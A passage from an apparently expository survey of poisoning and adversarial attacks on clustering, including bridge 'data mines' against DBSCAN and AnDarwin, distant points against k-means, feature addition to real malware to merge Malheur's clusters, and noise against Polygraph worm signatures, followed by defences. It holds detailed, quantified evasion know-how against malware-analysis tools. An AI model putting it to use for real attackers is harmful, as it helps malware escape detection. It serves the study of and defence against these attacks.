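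The attacker aims to make the analysts lose faith in the tool, which Crussell and Kegelmeyer call a confidence attack. If the attacker merges the clusters of two unrelated apps, honest developers look like plagiarists. The analysts then waste time on false alarms or give up on the tool.

AnDarwin represents an app as a set of features, each representing a kind of code that the app contains. It compares two apps by their Jaccard similarity, the number of features they share divided by the number that occur in either. Two apps are neighbours if their similarity is at least a threshold T, which serves as the radius.

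To merge two clusters, the attacker builds a chain of apps between them, in which each app is just similar enough to the next. Crussell and Kegelmeyer call these apps data mines. Suppose the apps at the two ends have the same number of features and share none. At each step the attacker swaps a fraction x of the features for features of the app at the far end. Two successive apps then have a similarity of (1 − x) / (1 + x). Setting this equal to T gives x = (1 − T) / (1 + T). The whole journey takes 1/x steps, and the number of mines is one less:

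(1 + T) / (1 − T) − 1.

This is enough for a minimum of two or three points, because each mine has itself and a neighbour on either side. For larger minimums the mines must stand closer together. *Attacking DBSCAN for Fun and Profit, Supplementary Material* gives the cost for any odd minimum M above three: replace T in the formula by its (M − 1)/2-th root, which is the square root for M = 5. Rounded up to whole apps, the formula gives these numbers of mines:

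| Similarity threshold T | Minimum of 2 or 3 | Minimum of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 17 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 37 |

The attacker may need up to 2M more mines to turn the apps at the two ends into core points, or ten for M = 5. If one end app has many more features than the other, the attacker must first enlarge the smaller one in steps. Each step can multiply its size by 1/T, so a tenfold difference adds about ten mines at a threshold of T = 0.8.

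The effort required for the attack does not depend on how many apps the two clusters contain. The defender can increase it by choosing a stricter threshold or a higher minimum, but DBSCAN then misses more real plagiarism. Crussell and Kegelmeyer concluded that changing the settings was of limited use and tried to detect the mines instead.

They tested the attack on 273 randomly selected clusters with 1,394 apps in total, and compared several orders of merging them. A few merges greatly reduced the accuracy of plagiarism detection. Accuracy fell especially fast when the attacker started with the clusters that contained the most original apps. No chain joined a third cluster by accident, probably because the apps are spread so thinly over the possible combinations of features. In denser data, such accidents could reduce the effort the attack takes.

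The attacker in this experiment knew the data and the features, and the mines were sets of features rather than finished apps. Crussell and Kegelmeyer thought that building apps with these features was feasible because analysing a program can give different results from running it. AnDarwin analyses an app's code, so an attacker can presumably add features with code that never runs. This would be harder to do against a tool that records what a program does when it runs.

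### Centres and far-away points

K-means is the standard centre-based algorithm. The user chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm looks for k centres that minimise the sum of squared distances from each point to its nearest centre. At the minimum, each centre is the mean of its cluster.

Take the points {0, 1, 2} and {10, 11, 12} with k = 2. The best centres are 1 and 11, and the cost is 4. Now the attacker adds one point at x, to the right of the data. If k-means keeps the two original groups, the new point joins the second one, and the total cost is

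4 + ¾(x − 11)².

Alternatively, the new point can have a centre to itself. The six original points then share the other centre, at 6, and the sum of squared distances is 154 wherever the new point is. This arrangement has the lower sum once (x − 11)² exceeds 200, which means x is above about 25.1. A single point at 26 therefore merges the two clusters, giving a d_c of √18. DBSCAN with a radius of, for instance, 2.5 would have discarded the same point as noise.

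Whether k-means finds this arrangement depends on where it starts. The usual procedure guesses the centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its points and repeats until nothing changes. If it starts from centres at 1 and 11 with the extra point at 30, it stops at once with the original groups intact, although merging them would give a smaller sum of squared distances from points to their centres. It merges them only if the extra point is beyond 43. Many programs run k-means from several starting positions and keep the result with the smallest sum, which normally improves the clustering but in this case helps the attacker.

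The attacker cannot use this attack if added points must lie within the range of the data. Both centres are then averages of points between 0 and 12, so they lie in that range too. The sample at 0 always belongs to the lower centre and the sample at 12 to the upper one, so no number of added points can merge the two groups completely. The attacker can still shift the boundary, but this takes many points. Adding eighty points, forty at 0 and forty at 3, makes k-means move only the sample at 2 into the other group.

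Even without a limit on the range, the attack gets harder as the clusters grow. Suppose each cluster has n points, the two centres are a distance D apart, and the attacker places m points together at a distance r beyond the nearer centre. Merging the clusters costs less than keeping them apart once

r > D √((n + m) / 2m).

For n = 3 and m = 1, this gives the 14.1 in the example. For clusters of 100, a single point must lie out at more than seven times the distance between the centres, and ten points at about 2.3 times that distance. In single linkage, by contrast, a bridge point works the same way regardless of cluster size.

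This fits the 2013 suspicion about averages. But the protection depends on keeping distant points out, and limiting each feature separately does this less well when there are many features.

### Altering a sample instead of adding one

The remaining evidence on averaging comes from attacks that change existing samples. Because they add no new samples, they are not strictly poisoning attacks, although some of their inventors call them that. An outsider could change only their own samples, for instance by modifying an app before uploading it.

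Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra (2019), in *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms*, alter a single sample so that other, untouched samples change cluster with it, an effect they call spill-over. The attacker takes two clusters and picks the sample in the first that is closest to the centre of the second. The attacker then tries different changes to this sample, re-clusters the data after each one and keeps the change with the largest d_c. To reduce the number of trials, the attacker fits a smooth surface to the results so far and uses it to choose the next change.

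In this black-box attack, the attacker does not know which clustering algorithm is used but has the data, an approximate version of the distance measure and a way to obtain the clustering of altered data. The altered sample must not look like an outlier. Chhabra and colleagues require that at least a tenth of the data set look as unusual as the altered sample by their own measure, which checks each feature separately. A sample that combines individually ordinary values in a strange way can therefore pass this check.

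Cinà and colleagues also alter existing samples. They use a genetic search that starts with one random pattern of changes. In each round, it picks an earlier pattern, favouring the more successful ones, and mixes it with the latest pattern. It then adds random mutations and resets a few entries to zero. Patterns score higher when they change the clustering a lot while altering few values by small amounts. To speed up the search, all changes push the chosen samples towards the centre of the other cluster.

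They compared their search with that of Chhabra and colleagues on the same data, again altering one sample. The table shows how many samples changed cluster, including the altered one, when both attacks had the same limit on the change to any feature. Ward's method, which appears in four rows, builds a tree of merges as single linkage does, but each step joins the two clusters whose merger increases the k-means objective least.

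| Algorithm and data | Size of the attacked cluster | Chhabra and colleagues | Cinà and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward, small digit images, 4s towards 1s | 181 | 24 | 24 |
| Ward, small digit images, 9s towards 8s | 164 | 21 | 21 |
| Ward, MNIST digits, 4s towards 1s | 192 | 11 | 12 |
| Ward, MNIST digits, 3s towards 2s | 176 | 2 | 12 |
| k-means, wheat kernels | 79 | 2 | 2 |
| k-means, hand postures | 209 | 5 | 5 |

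In the digit experiments of Chhabra and colleagues, the largest change to a pixel was between 58% and 74% of the range from black to white. Some pixels ended up brighter than the image format allows. When Cinà and colleagues clipped these pixels to legal values, the number of moved samples fell from 24 to 21 in the first row and from 11 to 9 in the third. Their own attack stayed within the legal range and often altered far fewer pixels. For the MNIST 3s, it changed about 30 of the 784 pixels, compared with 413 for the attack by Chhabra and colleagues.

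The k-means rows show much less damage. On the wheat kernels, only one unaltered sample switched clusters. A better search did not increase the number of such samples on either data set, but it achieved the same result with smaller changes.

The effect is small because a single sample has little influence on a k-means centre. If a sample x leaves a cluster of n samples with centre c, the centre moves by ‖x − c‖ / (n − 1), which for the 79 wheat kernels is 1/78 of the distance between x and c. Chhabra and colleagues prove that this shift can make another sample change cluster, but only under conditions that amount to that sample lying almost exactly between the two centres. In the example with {0, 1, 2} and {10, 11, 12}, moving the sample at 2 to 11 does not change any other sample's cluster.

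Ward's method also relies on means, yet altering one digit moved up to 13% of a cluster. This is probably because the method can't undo a merge, so if the altered sample changes an early one, a whole branch can end up in the other cluster. The table does not prove this, since no data set in it was clustered with both algorithms.

In a larger experiment, Cinà and colleagues tested Ward's method, k-means and spectral clustering on the same images. Spectral clustering groups samples by their links in a graph of similarities. The team took 800 pictures of ankle boots and 800 of shirts from FashionMNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of clothing, and altered between 1% and 60% of the boots, using 110 rounds of search. Agreement with the original clustering fell steadily for all three methods as the attacker changed more boots by larger amounts, though k-means held up better than spectral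 clustering. Averaging therefore protects k-means much better against one altered sample than against hundreds.

Running the clustering many times and keeping the best result did not solve the problem either. Cinà and colleagues attacked a system that ran k-means 20 times on newsgroup articles about baseball and guns and kept the clustering with the best-separated clusters. Its results deteriorated considerably, as did those of a similar system based on spectral clustering.

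These attacks need a lot of access for black-box attacks. The attacker submits 110 versions of the data set, one per round, and sees the complete clustering each time. Cinà and colleagues prove that their search eventually finds the best possible change if the number of rounds is unlimited, but not that it does so within 110. In a more realistic experiment, the attacker prepared the changes on one random sample of 1,600 clothing images, and the researchers then applied them to a different sample from the same collection. Clustering quality still fell, so an attacker who lacks the defender's data may be able to prepare the attack on similar data.

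### Clusters of learned features and of networks

Image-clustering systems often group features computed by a neural network instead of raw pixels. Better features alone do not prevent these attacks. Cinà and colleagues used the ResNet50 network to compute features for photographs of aeroplanes, frogs and cars. The features improved the initial clusters, but the attack still damaged them, and the gap between k-means and spectral clustering widened.

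In that experiment the attacker changed the features directly and left the network alone. *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning* (2025) examines attackers who instead change the input images, so that the network computes misleading features and the clustering goes wrong. It reports that defences designed for image classifiers work poorly when adapted to this setting. As in that experiment, the attacker alters samples about to be clustered, not the training data.

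In deep contrastive clustering, a network learns features and clusters together, without labels. It makes the features of two altered copies of the same image similar, and those of different images dissimilar. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) describes how an attacker who can influence the training data can plant a backdoor in such a network. The attacker can then manipulate how other images are grouped while clean images are clustered as before, so a defender who only checks the quality of the clusters on clean data would not notice the attack. Backdoors in classifiers usually tie a hidden pattern to a class label. Clustering has no labels, so this attack distorts the arrangement of the features, and the training step that makes features similar helps to implant the distortion.

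Clustering can also mean finding communities in a network of people or accounts. In *Attacking and Securing Community Detection* (2025), the attacker is a group whose members don't want the algorithm to recognise them as a group, much like the people with something to hide in Dutrisac and Skillicorn's work. In the paper's example, a network of transactions between users, removing one link is enough to put the targeted members in different communities. Removing a link is the reverse of adding a bridge point, which creates a connection.

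*Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* (2025) tests neural networks that find communities in graphs against two established attacks, Nettack and Metattack. Nettack makes small changes to links and to the attributes of members, and preserves statistical properties of the graph so that the changes are hard to notice. Metattack treats the links as settings to optimise, to find the changes that most increase the errors of a neural network trained on the altered data. Both attacks require control over existing links or attributes. A criminal group may have that control over its own transactions, but somebody who uploads files to a malware-scanning service can only add samples.

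## Poisoning the clustering of malware behaviour

To poison a malware clustering through a scanning service, an attacker has to upload working programs, not just choose a list of numbers. Biggio and colleagues dealt with this problem in their 2014 attack on Malheur, a tool that clusters malware by behaviour.

Analysts rely on clusters because examining malware by hand is slow. A full analysis of one specimen can take hours or days, according to *ClarAVy* (2025), which presents a tool for naming malware families. If a cluster contains only one family, an analyst can study a few members and write a signature for all of them. *Clustering Malware at Scale* (2025) therefore judges clusterings mainly by homogeneity, the degree to which each cluster contains a single family. A cluster that merges several families is much less useful, because the behaviour its members share may be so ordinary that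 harmless programs show it too.

*Automatic Analysis of Malware Behavior using Machine Learning* (Rieck, Trinius and colleagues, 2009) introduced the method behind Malheur and tested it on 33,698 real files, which the antivirus company Sunbelt Software had collected in one week of August 2009 and also used to write its signatures. The files came from honeypots, from scanners on customers' machines and from exchanges with other companies. An attacker's file may spread through such exchanges to companies the attacker never contacted.

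### How Malheur turns behaviour into points

Malheur starts from the report of a sandbox, which was CWSandbox in the original work. The sandbox runs the program and intercepts its system calls, which are requests to the operating system, such as to open a file. Each call is then converted to a row of short codes in a format called MIST. In a row beginning "03 05", 03 stands for the file system and 05 for moving a file. The details of the call follow, with stable ones such as directory names first and changeable ones such as process numbers last. The user chooses how far along the row Malheur reads. At level 1 it reads only the type of call, and at level 2 it also reads details such as directories and file extensions.

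Next, Malheur lists all the sequences of q consecutive events in the report, known as q-grams. Each possible q-gram is a feature, with the value 1 if it occurs in the report, however often, and 0 if it does not. For example, suppose a program opens a file, writes to it, opens another and writes again. With q = 2, open–write and write–open have the value 1, even though open–write occurs twice, while open–open and write–write have the value 0.

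Malheur then scales each vector to length 1, because long reports would otherwise lie far from short ones merely because they contain more events. If a program has a features, each of them now has the value 1/√a. The distance between two programs with a and b features, of which they share c, is

d = √(2 − 2c / √(ab)).

The distance between two programs is 0 if they have the same features and √2, or about 1.41, if they have none in common. Two programs with ten features each that share eight are about 0.63 apart.

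Malheur applies hierarchical clustering to these distances and cuts the resulting tree at a chosen height. It can also compare a new program with those already clustered. If the nearest neighbour is close enough, the new program joins that neighbour's cluster. Otherwise Malheur treats it as unknown. A faulty cluster can therefore affect how Malheur sorts later programs.

### Adding behaviour to working malware

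An attacker who has calculated an ideal feature vector must then find a program that produces it, which researchers call inverting the feature mapping. With Malheur, the midpoint of two samples usually corresponds to no program. For example, the midpoint of (0, 1) and (1, 0) is (½, ½), but a program with both features has the vector (1/√2, 1/√2) after scaling. The attacker also cannot freely remove features, because a program may stop working without some of its actions.

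Biggio and colleagues therefore allowed only feature addition. The attacker takes working malware and adds events to its behaviour, leaving the original instructions in place. The poisoned file does not need to infect anyone, but if it were harmless, an antivirus check might remove it before clustering. Most studies of malware clustering assume such a filter, according to *Clustering Malware at Scale*. In practice, the filter may miss some harmless files. One of the largest clusters that Rieck and colleagues found in the Sunbelt files consisted of harmless self-extracting archives.

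To build a bridge, the attacker finds the closest pair of programs from two clusters and copies the one with fewer features. The attacker then adds features that only the other program has, until the copy is as close as possible to equidistant from the two programs. In Biggio and colleagues' example, this bridges (0, 1) and (1, 0) with (1/√2, 1/√2), which is 0.77 from each.

Such a bridge spans a shorter distance than a true midpoint would. The copy keeps every feature of the first program, but scaling reduces their values as new features are added. When a program grows from ten features to thirteen, the value of each original feature falls from 0.32 to 0.28. The table shows the effect for two programs with ten features each, where the final bridge has all the features of both.

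| Features in common | Distance between the programs | Half that distance | Distance from the bridge to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Under single linkage, a single bridge works only if it lies within the cut-off distance of both programs. At a cut-off of 0.49, this bridge joins programs that share eight features but just fails for those that share seven, whereas a true midpoint would still join programs that share six. The attacker can join programs that are further apart with a chain of files. For programs that share seven features, three files are enough. Two are copies of the programs, each with one feature added, and the third is the full bridge between them. But a search that judges each file by its immediate effect is unlikely to start a chain.

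(Biggio and colleagues warn that the bridge may sometimes be farther from both programs than they are from each other. The distance formula rules this out if all the added features come from the other program, as they describe. But the bridge already fails once it lies beyond the cut-off.)

### The attack on Malheur

Biggio and colleagues used two collections of malware. The first had 3,131 samples from the three years up to August 2009. It seems to be the reference set that Rieck and colleagues used to calibrate Malheur. They describe that set as 3,133 reports from 24 families. It was cleaner than a daily feed because they had kept only samples that a majority of six antivirus products assigned to the same family, dropped families with fewer than 20 samples, and limited the largest to 300 samples.

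The second collection had 657 samples from 2013. It covered five of Kaspersky's ten most common detections, with 112 to 150 samples of each. Two of the five have catch-all names, Trojan.Win32.Generic and DangerousObject.Multi.Generic, so each may well contain several malware families.

Biggio and colleagues ran Malheur with single linkage and the simplest features, single events at level 1. This gave only 85 distinct features for the older samples and 78 for the newer ones. They split each collection at random into two halves, used the first to choose the cut-off that best recovered the known families, and attacked the clustering of the second. They repeated this five times and averaged the results. The cut-off averaged 0.49 for the older samples and 0.63 for the newer ones. It apparently stayed fixed during the attack, although the paper also describes the more lenient rule of 2013.

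They measured the damage by the clustering distance d_c, the number of clusters and the F-measure, which compares the clusters with the known families. The F-measure combines two shares. Precision is the share of samples that belong to the most common family in their cluster, and recall is the share that lie in the cluster holding most of their family. With precision π and recall ρ,

F = 2πρ / (π + ρ).

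If all the samples in the reference set fell into one cluster, recall would be 100%. Precision would be 300 out of 3,133, or about 10%, because the largest families have 300 samples each. The F-measure would then be about 17%, compared with the 95% that Rieck and colleagues reported on this set with their own settings.

The attacker had six strategies. Three were the bridge methods of 2013. Random and Random (Best) now copied randomly chosen malware and added a random number of features to it. The sixth, F-measure (Best), tested the same candidates as Bridge (Best) but kept the one that lowered the F-measure most. It required the correct family of every sample, which a real attacker would be unlikely to know.

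On the older samples, Malheur found about 40 clusters before the attack. Bridge (Best) and F-measure (Best) reduced them to 5 when the attacker's files made up 2% of the data, and to a single cluster at 5%. The two bridge methods that take less computation needed slightly more files. Random did no damage because its files were too far from everything else and formed their own clusters. Random (Best) was slightly more effective. Since F-measure (Best) was about as effective as Bridge (Best), the attacker apparently lost little by not knowing the families.

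The number of files the attack needs probably depends less on the size of the collection than the percentages suggest. It depends on how many clusters must be merged and how wide the gaps between them are. Half of the older collection is about 1,565 samples, so 2% is about 32 files. These files removed about 35 clusters, roughly one each. The last few gaps were probably wider, as the attacker may have needed up to 50 more files to merge the remaining five clusters. In the Sunbelt week, Malheur found 434 clusters. At one file per merger, joining them all would take 433 files, or about 1.3% of the week's total. This extrapolation is rough, because those clusters came from different settings and nobody measured the gaps between them in this way.

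### Why the attack stalled on the 2013 samples

On the newer samples, the bridge attacks stalled before they had merged everything. The remaining candidates were too far from the programs they were meant to connect, so Malheur put them in clusters of their own. Biggio and colleagues suggest this may be due to the smaller number of features, which gives the attacker fewer ways to adjust a file. They therefore propose restricting the features as a possible way to make clustering more robust.

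The evidence for this explanation is weak. The two collections differ by only seven features (78 against 85), and they also differ in size, age and choice of families. The looser cut-off of 0.63 should have made bridging easier. A simpler possibility is that the clusters of newer samples were further apart. To test whether the number of features matters, one would have to remove some from the older samples and repeat the attack.

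The damage on the newer samples was also substantial. Bridge (Best) reached a d_c of 250 with 329 samples under attack. Biggio and colleagues read this as 250 pairs of samples that had changed their grouping, but their own formula defines d_c as the square root of the number of ordered pairs that changed. If the plotted value follows the formula, the attack changed 62,500 ordered pairs, or 31,250 unordered ones. That is about 58% of the 53,956 pairs among the 329 samples, whereas 250 pairs would be about 0.5%.

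The results for the older samples support this reading. With about 1,565 samples under attack, the formula limits d_c to about 1,565, and the plot's scale ends at 1,600. A plot of the number of pairs would need a far larger scale, because merging 40 clusters into one changes most of the 1.2 million pairs.

The corrected figure also implies that the attack must have gathered more than half of the samples into one cluster. With a fixed cut-off, adding files can merge single-linkage clusters but not split them, so the attack put 58% of all pairs together for the first time. However, the original clustering may already have matched the families poorly. The plotted F-measure scale for the newer samples ends at 72%, so even the clean clustering probably scored no higher.

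### What Malheur's usual settings would change

Biggio and colleagues switched off prototypes, one of Malheur's main features. Comparing every pair of programs takes too long in a large collection, so Malheur normally picks a small number of representative programs, called prototypes. It starts with one and repeatedly adds the program farthest from all those chosen so far, until every program is close enough to a prototype. Rieck and colleagues clustered only the prototypes, then put every other program in the cluster of its nearest prototype. In the Sunbelt week, 1,805 prototypes represented the whole collection.

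Malheur also uses complete linkage to cluster the prototypes, so a bridge file could not join two clusters by itself. Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that prototypes would require a very different attack, which they left to future work. But prototypes do not necessarily make Malheur safe. The next prototype is always the program farthest from those already chosen, so a sufficiently unusual file will become one. An attacker could therefore choose some of the points used for clustering, and might adapt the separate attack on complete linkage.

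The features were also simpler than in the original work by Rieck and colleagues, who used sequences of two events and, for the Sunbelt files, also read the details at level 2. These settings can produce more than 100,000 features from a thousand reports. To imitate another program, an attacker must then reproduce the order of its calls and their details. Biggio and colleagues doubt that this would stop a sophisticated attacker, who controls everything the program does. Rieck and colleagues had argued that a program imitating another family at this level would have to carry out real malicious actions. That requirement may deter someone who wants malware to behave harmlessly, but it may not deter a poisoner, whose files are malware anyway.

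In daily use, Malheur would first assign new files to known clusters and then group only the rest. Of the Sunbelt files, it assigned 22,472 to known clusters, grouped 7,617 into new ones and held back 3,609 because their groups had fewer than ten members. An attacker's file that lies close to a known cluster would join it and could not act as a bridge. The attacker would have to place files among new families before Malheur had formed clusters for those families. But a successful merger could last, because Malheur stores the prototypes of each new cluster and uses them to sort later files. Files that failed to connect anything would be processed again with a later batch and might connect something then.

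The attacker in the 2014 experiment also knew every sample under attack and the exact cut-off. Biggio and colleagues suggest that a real attacker could deliberately underestimate the cut-off. An attacker who assumed 0.40 instead of 0.49 would place files closer together and need more of them. Using a substitute collection could be a bigger problem, because a file designed to bridge two programs is of little use if the defender has neither program nor anything similar. The experiment did not test this. It also used feature vectors, and Biggio and colleagues do not describe rebuilding the modified programs and running them in the sandbox again.

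### Earlier attacks on worm signatures

Researchers had already shown in 2006 that malware could corrupt the signatures used to detect it. They attacked Polygraph, which generates signatures for worms, programs that spread by themselves between computers. Polygraph collects suspicious network traffic and looks for strings of bytes that all copies of a worm share. A worm can disguise most of its code differently in each copy, but it usually needs certain fixed bytes to exploit a weakness in the software it attacks.

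Polygraph uses hierarchical clustering to separate worm traffic from the harmless traffic, or noise, that it also collects. It repeatedly merges the two groups whose common strings are least likely to match harmless traffic. Its developers reported that it could handle 80% noise. *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) found that an attacker who designed the noise could prevent Polygraph from generating reliable signatures with only 50%.

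Each time the worm attacks a computer, it also sends a fake message that contains random strings from that copy of the worm but lacks the bytes needed for the exploit. If the computer is a honeypot, both messages end up in Polygraph's collection. Suppose each byte has the same probability p of appearing in harmless traffic. A signature of L bytes then matches harmless traffic with probability p^L, so a longer signature looks more specific. If a worm and its fake share ten random bytes, while two copies of the worm share only the six bytes of the exploit, Polygraph merges the worm with its fake. The resulting signature matches that copy but misses the next. Polygraph does not correct the mistake by merging two such pairs, because the resulting signature would contain only ordinary protocol text and match too much harmless traffic.

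Like the bridge attack, this one exploits a greedy clustering algorithm that cannot undo a merger. Two of its inventors, Perdisci and Lee, later built the system for clustering web malware that Biggio and colleagues used in their 2013 experiment.

Newsome, Karp and Song, who developed Polygraph, replied in *Paragraph* that a defender could prevent this attack by first running suspicious messages through software that detects whether they take control of a program. The fakes do not, so they would never enter the collection. But Newsome and colleagues also showed that an attacker can mislead Polygraph using only genuine worms.

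In one of their attacks, the worm chooses from α irrelevant strings and includes each of them in any given copy with probability p. Polygraph's simplest method builds the signature from all the strings that occur in every copy it has seen. After s copies, about αp^s of the irrelevant strings have appeared every time by chance and become part of the signature. A new copy escapes unless it contains all of them, so the share of copies that the signature misses is

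1 − p^(αp^s).

The attacker does best with p = e^(−1/s). With 400 irrelevant strings and 100 copies seen, p is about 0.99, about 147 of the strings end up in the signature, and 77% of new copies escape it. Newsome and colleagues calculated that such attacks could let a worm infect 33% of vulnerable computers despite Polygraph's clustering, even in a scenario that favoured the defender. Without the attacks, Polygraph could stop the worm after it had infected 0.5%.

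Feature addition against Malheur uses the same idea. The files are real malware, so a filter that checks only for malware accepts them, and their added behaviour corrupts the clustering.

In *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) asked whether a better algorithm could solve the problem for signatures. The slides for their work present lower bounds on how quickly any algorithm of this type can find the right signature against an adversary. These bounds concern learning from strings in traffic, so they do not automatically apply to clustering.

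### Malware feeds and labels in 2025 and 2026

Later poisoning research has often studied malware detectors, which learn from files labelled as malicious or harmless. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reviews attacks that make a detector accept chosen types of malware as harmless while still recognising the rest. Two algorithms it describes also evade the sphere defence, which discards training samples too far from the centre of their class. The more successful one worked 91% of the time when the attacker supplied 15% of the training data. The review also cites the collapse of Malheur's 40 clusters into one when the attacker supplied 5% of the data, but this result holds only for the older samples.

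How well malware clustering resists deliberate poisoning is still largely an open question, and *Malware Clustering in the Wild* (Raguvir S, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the methods used, lists it as a subject for future research. The survey finds that k-means is the most common choice and that hierarchical and density-based methods have become more popular since about 2020. The Malheur experiment therefore provides little direct evidence about many current systems.

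One system in the survey, which resembles Malheur, clustered more than 600,000 ransomware samples with HDBSCAN, a hierarchical relative of DBSCAN, and generated family signatures from the clusters. HDBSCAN uses single linkage, but first increases the distances around points that have few close neighbours. A lone bridge file would therefore count as far away, so an attacker would probably need several similar files at each step. However, the features included the Windows functions that a program imports. A program can import functions it never uses, so adding features may be easier than adding behaviour recorded in a sandbox, as with AnDarwin.

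An attacker might also target the family labels that researchers use to check clusters. *ClarAVy* reports that labels for large collections usually come from antivirus scanners. Its tool combines many scanners' results into the most likely family and a confidence score, so one scanner's mistake won't necessarily determine the label. But scanners can agree on a doubtful file, as they did with the broken ransomware variants in the McAfee case.

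Wrong labels could affect the clustering itself if analysts use them to choose the cut-off. In the 2014 experiment, Biggio and colleagues chose the cut-off with a clean half of the data and added the attacker's files only to the other half. A company that calibrates its clustering on files from the same feed it clusters can't be sure the calibration files are clean. If an attacker could raise the cut-off with mislabelled files, they would need fewer bridges afterwards.

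## Defences for clustering

Neither of the malware papers by Biggio and colleagues tested a defence. In 2013, they suggested that future work treat clustering as a game in which the defender designs an algorithm knowing that the attacker will respond with the best attack on it. Other researchers had already done this for classifiers and regression. In 2014, after the attack stalled on the newer malware, Biggio and colleagues suggested restricting the features. But in the same paper they concluded that the weakness lies in the clustering algorithms and that changing the features can hardly fix it, and called for more robust algorithms.

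Neither paper worked out the game or tested restricted features. Researchers have done a good deal of work on more robust algorithms, but much of it comes from statistics and deals with outliers rather than attackers.

### Trimming the worst-fitting points

A simple defence is to leave out the points that fit the clusters worst. In trimmed k-means, as Ackerman and colleagues describe it, the user sets the share of points to discard, and the algorithm discards those whose removal minimises the k-means objective for the remaining points.

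Letting the algorithm discard one point undoes the distant-point attack on k-means. In the earlier example, a point at 26 merged the groups {0, 1, 2} and {10, 11, 12}. Discarding that point restores the two groups and gives the smallest sum of squared distances to the cluster centres, which is 4. Every arrangement that keeps the point at 26 has a sum of at least 110.

The attacker can respond by adding more points than the algorithm may discard. With two points at 26 and one discard, the optimal clustering gives the attacker's points their own cluster, discards a sample at one end of the genuine data and groups the other five together. The defender therefore has to guess the attacker's share of the data and trim at least that much. Trimming also removes genuine data when nobody attacks, because the algorithm always discards its quota. On the six clean points, it would discard the point at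 0, 2, 10 or 12.

Bridge points are harder to trim because they lie among the data. An example is two columns of five samples in a plane, 3 apart, each with samples at heights −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Single linkage with a cut-off of 2 separates the columns, but a bridge point halfway between the two middle samples joins them. The bridge point is only 1.5 from the centre of either column, while the end samples are 2 from the centre of their own. Trimmed k-means, run as a filter before single linkage, would therefore discard the four end samples first. It would remove the bridge point only if it discarded five of the eleven points, four of them genuine.

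Having many features can make this worse. Suppose samples typically lie at a distance R from their cluster's centre, and two centres are D apart. With many features, the deviations of two unrelated samples are nearly at right angles to each other and to the line between the centres. A bridge placed midway between one sample from each cluster then lies about √(D²/4 + R²/2) from either centre. This is less than R when D is below about 1.4R, so a filter based on distance from the centre would rate the bridge as more typical than most real samples.

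### Correcting distances for density

A bridge point in an empty gap has few neighbours, even if it is close to a centre. HDBSCAN uses this by changing the distances before it applies single linkage. For a chosen number k, the core distance of a sample is the radius within which it has k samples, counting itself. The mutual-reachability distance between samples a and b is

d_k(a, b) = max{ core_k(a), core_k(b), d(a, b) }.

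At k = 2 this is the ordinary distance, because no sample is closer to a than its nearest neighbour. A higher k moves isolated samples farther from the rest. Robust single linkage, a related method, uses the same formula but divides d(a, b) by a constant of at least 1. At the same cut-off, this lets samples in dense regions connect over somewhat longer distances.

Suppose there are two clusters of ten samples spaced 0.1 apart, one from 0.1 to 1.0 and the other from 8.0 to 8.9, so the gap between them is 7. The cut-off is 2. Under ordinary single linkage, an attacker can join the clusters with three bridge points, for instance at 2.6, 4.5 and 6.4. With k = 5, the points at 2.6 and 6.4 still have small enough core distances, because each has five genuine samples within 2 of it. But the point at 4.5 has only itself and the other two bridge points within that radius, so the attacker must add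 two more close to it. For any k from 3 to 10, the attacker needs k points in total.

If the gap is narrower, with the second cluster starting at 6.0 instead, two points at 2.5 and 4.5 are enough for every k up to 8. Each point is near one of the clusters, and the genuine samples there provide the required density.

| k | Bridge points needed, gap of 7 | Bridge points needed, gap of 5 | Smallest isolated cluster that survives |
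|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 samples |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 samples |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 samples |
| 8 | 8 | 2 | 8 samples |

The last column shows the drawback for the defender. Suppose a genuine family has four samples near 20. At k = 5, the fifth sample counted for each of them is in another cluster, more than 11 away, so a cut-off of 2 splits the family into four isolated points. This matters for malware because a new family may start with only a few samples.

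These numbers illustrate a small version of the game that Biggio and colleagues had in mind. The defender picks k, and the attacker, who sees k, places up to m points. With the wide gap, the defender can rule out a merger by setting k to m + 1, but loses every isolated family of m or fewer samples. With the narrow gap, no k up to 8 makes any difference to an attacker with two points.

In the Malheur experiment, a single file was apparently enough to bridge many of the gaps between clusters. If the clusters were tight, the attacker might have needed little more than a second file per merger to overcome density correction at the same cut-off. This estimate is extrapolated from points on a line and would need testing on real malware features.

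### What the theory guarantees

The breakdown point measures an estimate's robustness as the smallest share of bad data that can make it arbitrarily wrong. One bad value is enough for a mean, while a median withstands anything short of half the data. *Dissolution point and isolation robustness* (Hennig, 2008) adapts the idea to individual clusters. A cluster's dissolution point depends on how similar the original cluster is to its best match after someone adds points.

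We can call a cluster dissolved when its Jaccard similarity to its best match is one half or less. If a bridge merges a cluster of 3 with a cluster of 10, the smaller cluster has a similarity of 3/13 to the result and is dissolved, while the larger has a similarity of 10/13 and survives. The clustering distance d_c counts only the 30 changed pairs. Whether the larger cluster survives matters to an analyst because a signature written for that family may still be usable.

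This measure applies wherever the added points lie, so it covers an attacker who adapts to the algorithm. Its weakness is that the result differs from cluster to cluster, as Hennig stresses. A defender who has only the poisoned data cannot easily work out how robust the clean clusters were.

Ackerman and colleagues give an explicit bound for k-means. They measure damage by δ, the share of pairs of genuine samples whose grouping changes, which equals d_c² / (n(n − 1)) for n samples. Their theorem requires a fixed number of clusters k and a limit of 1 on the distance between any two points, including the attacker's. The genuine clusters must also be well separated. If s is the largest distance within a cluster, every distance between clusters must exceed αs. With r attack points per genuine sample and no cluster holding more than a share β of the genuine samples,

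δ ≤ (8/α²)(1 + 4r/s²) + 2kβ².

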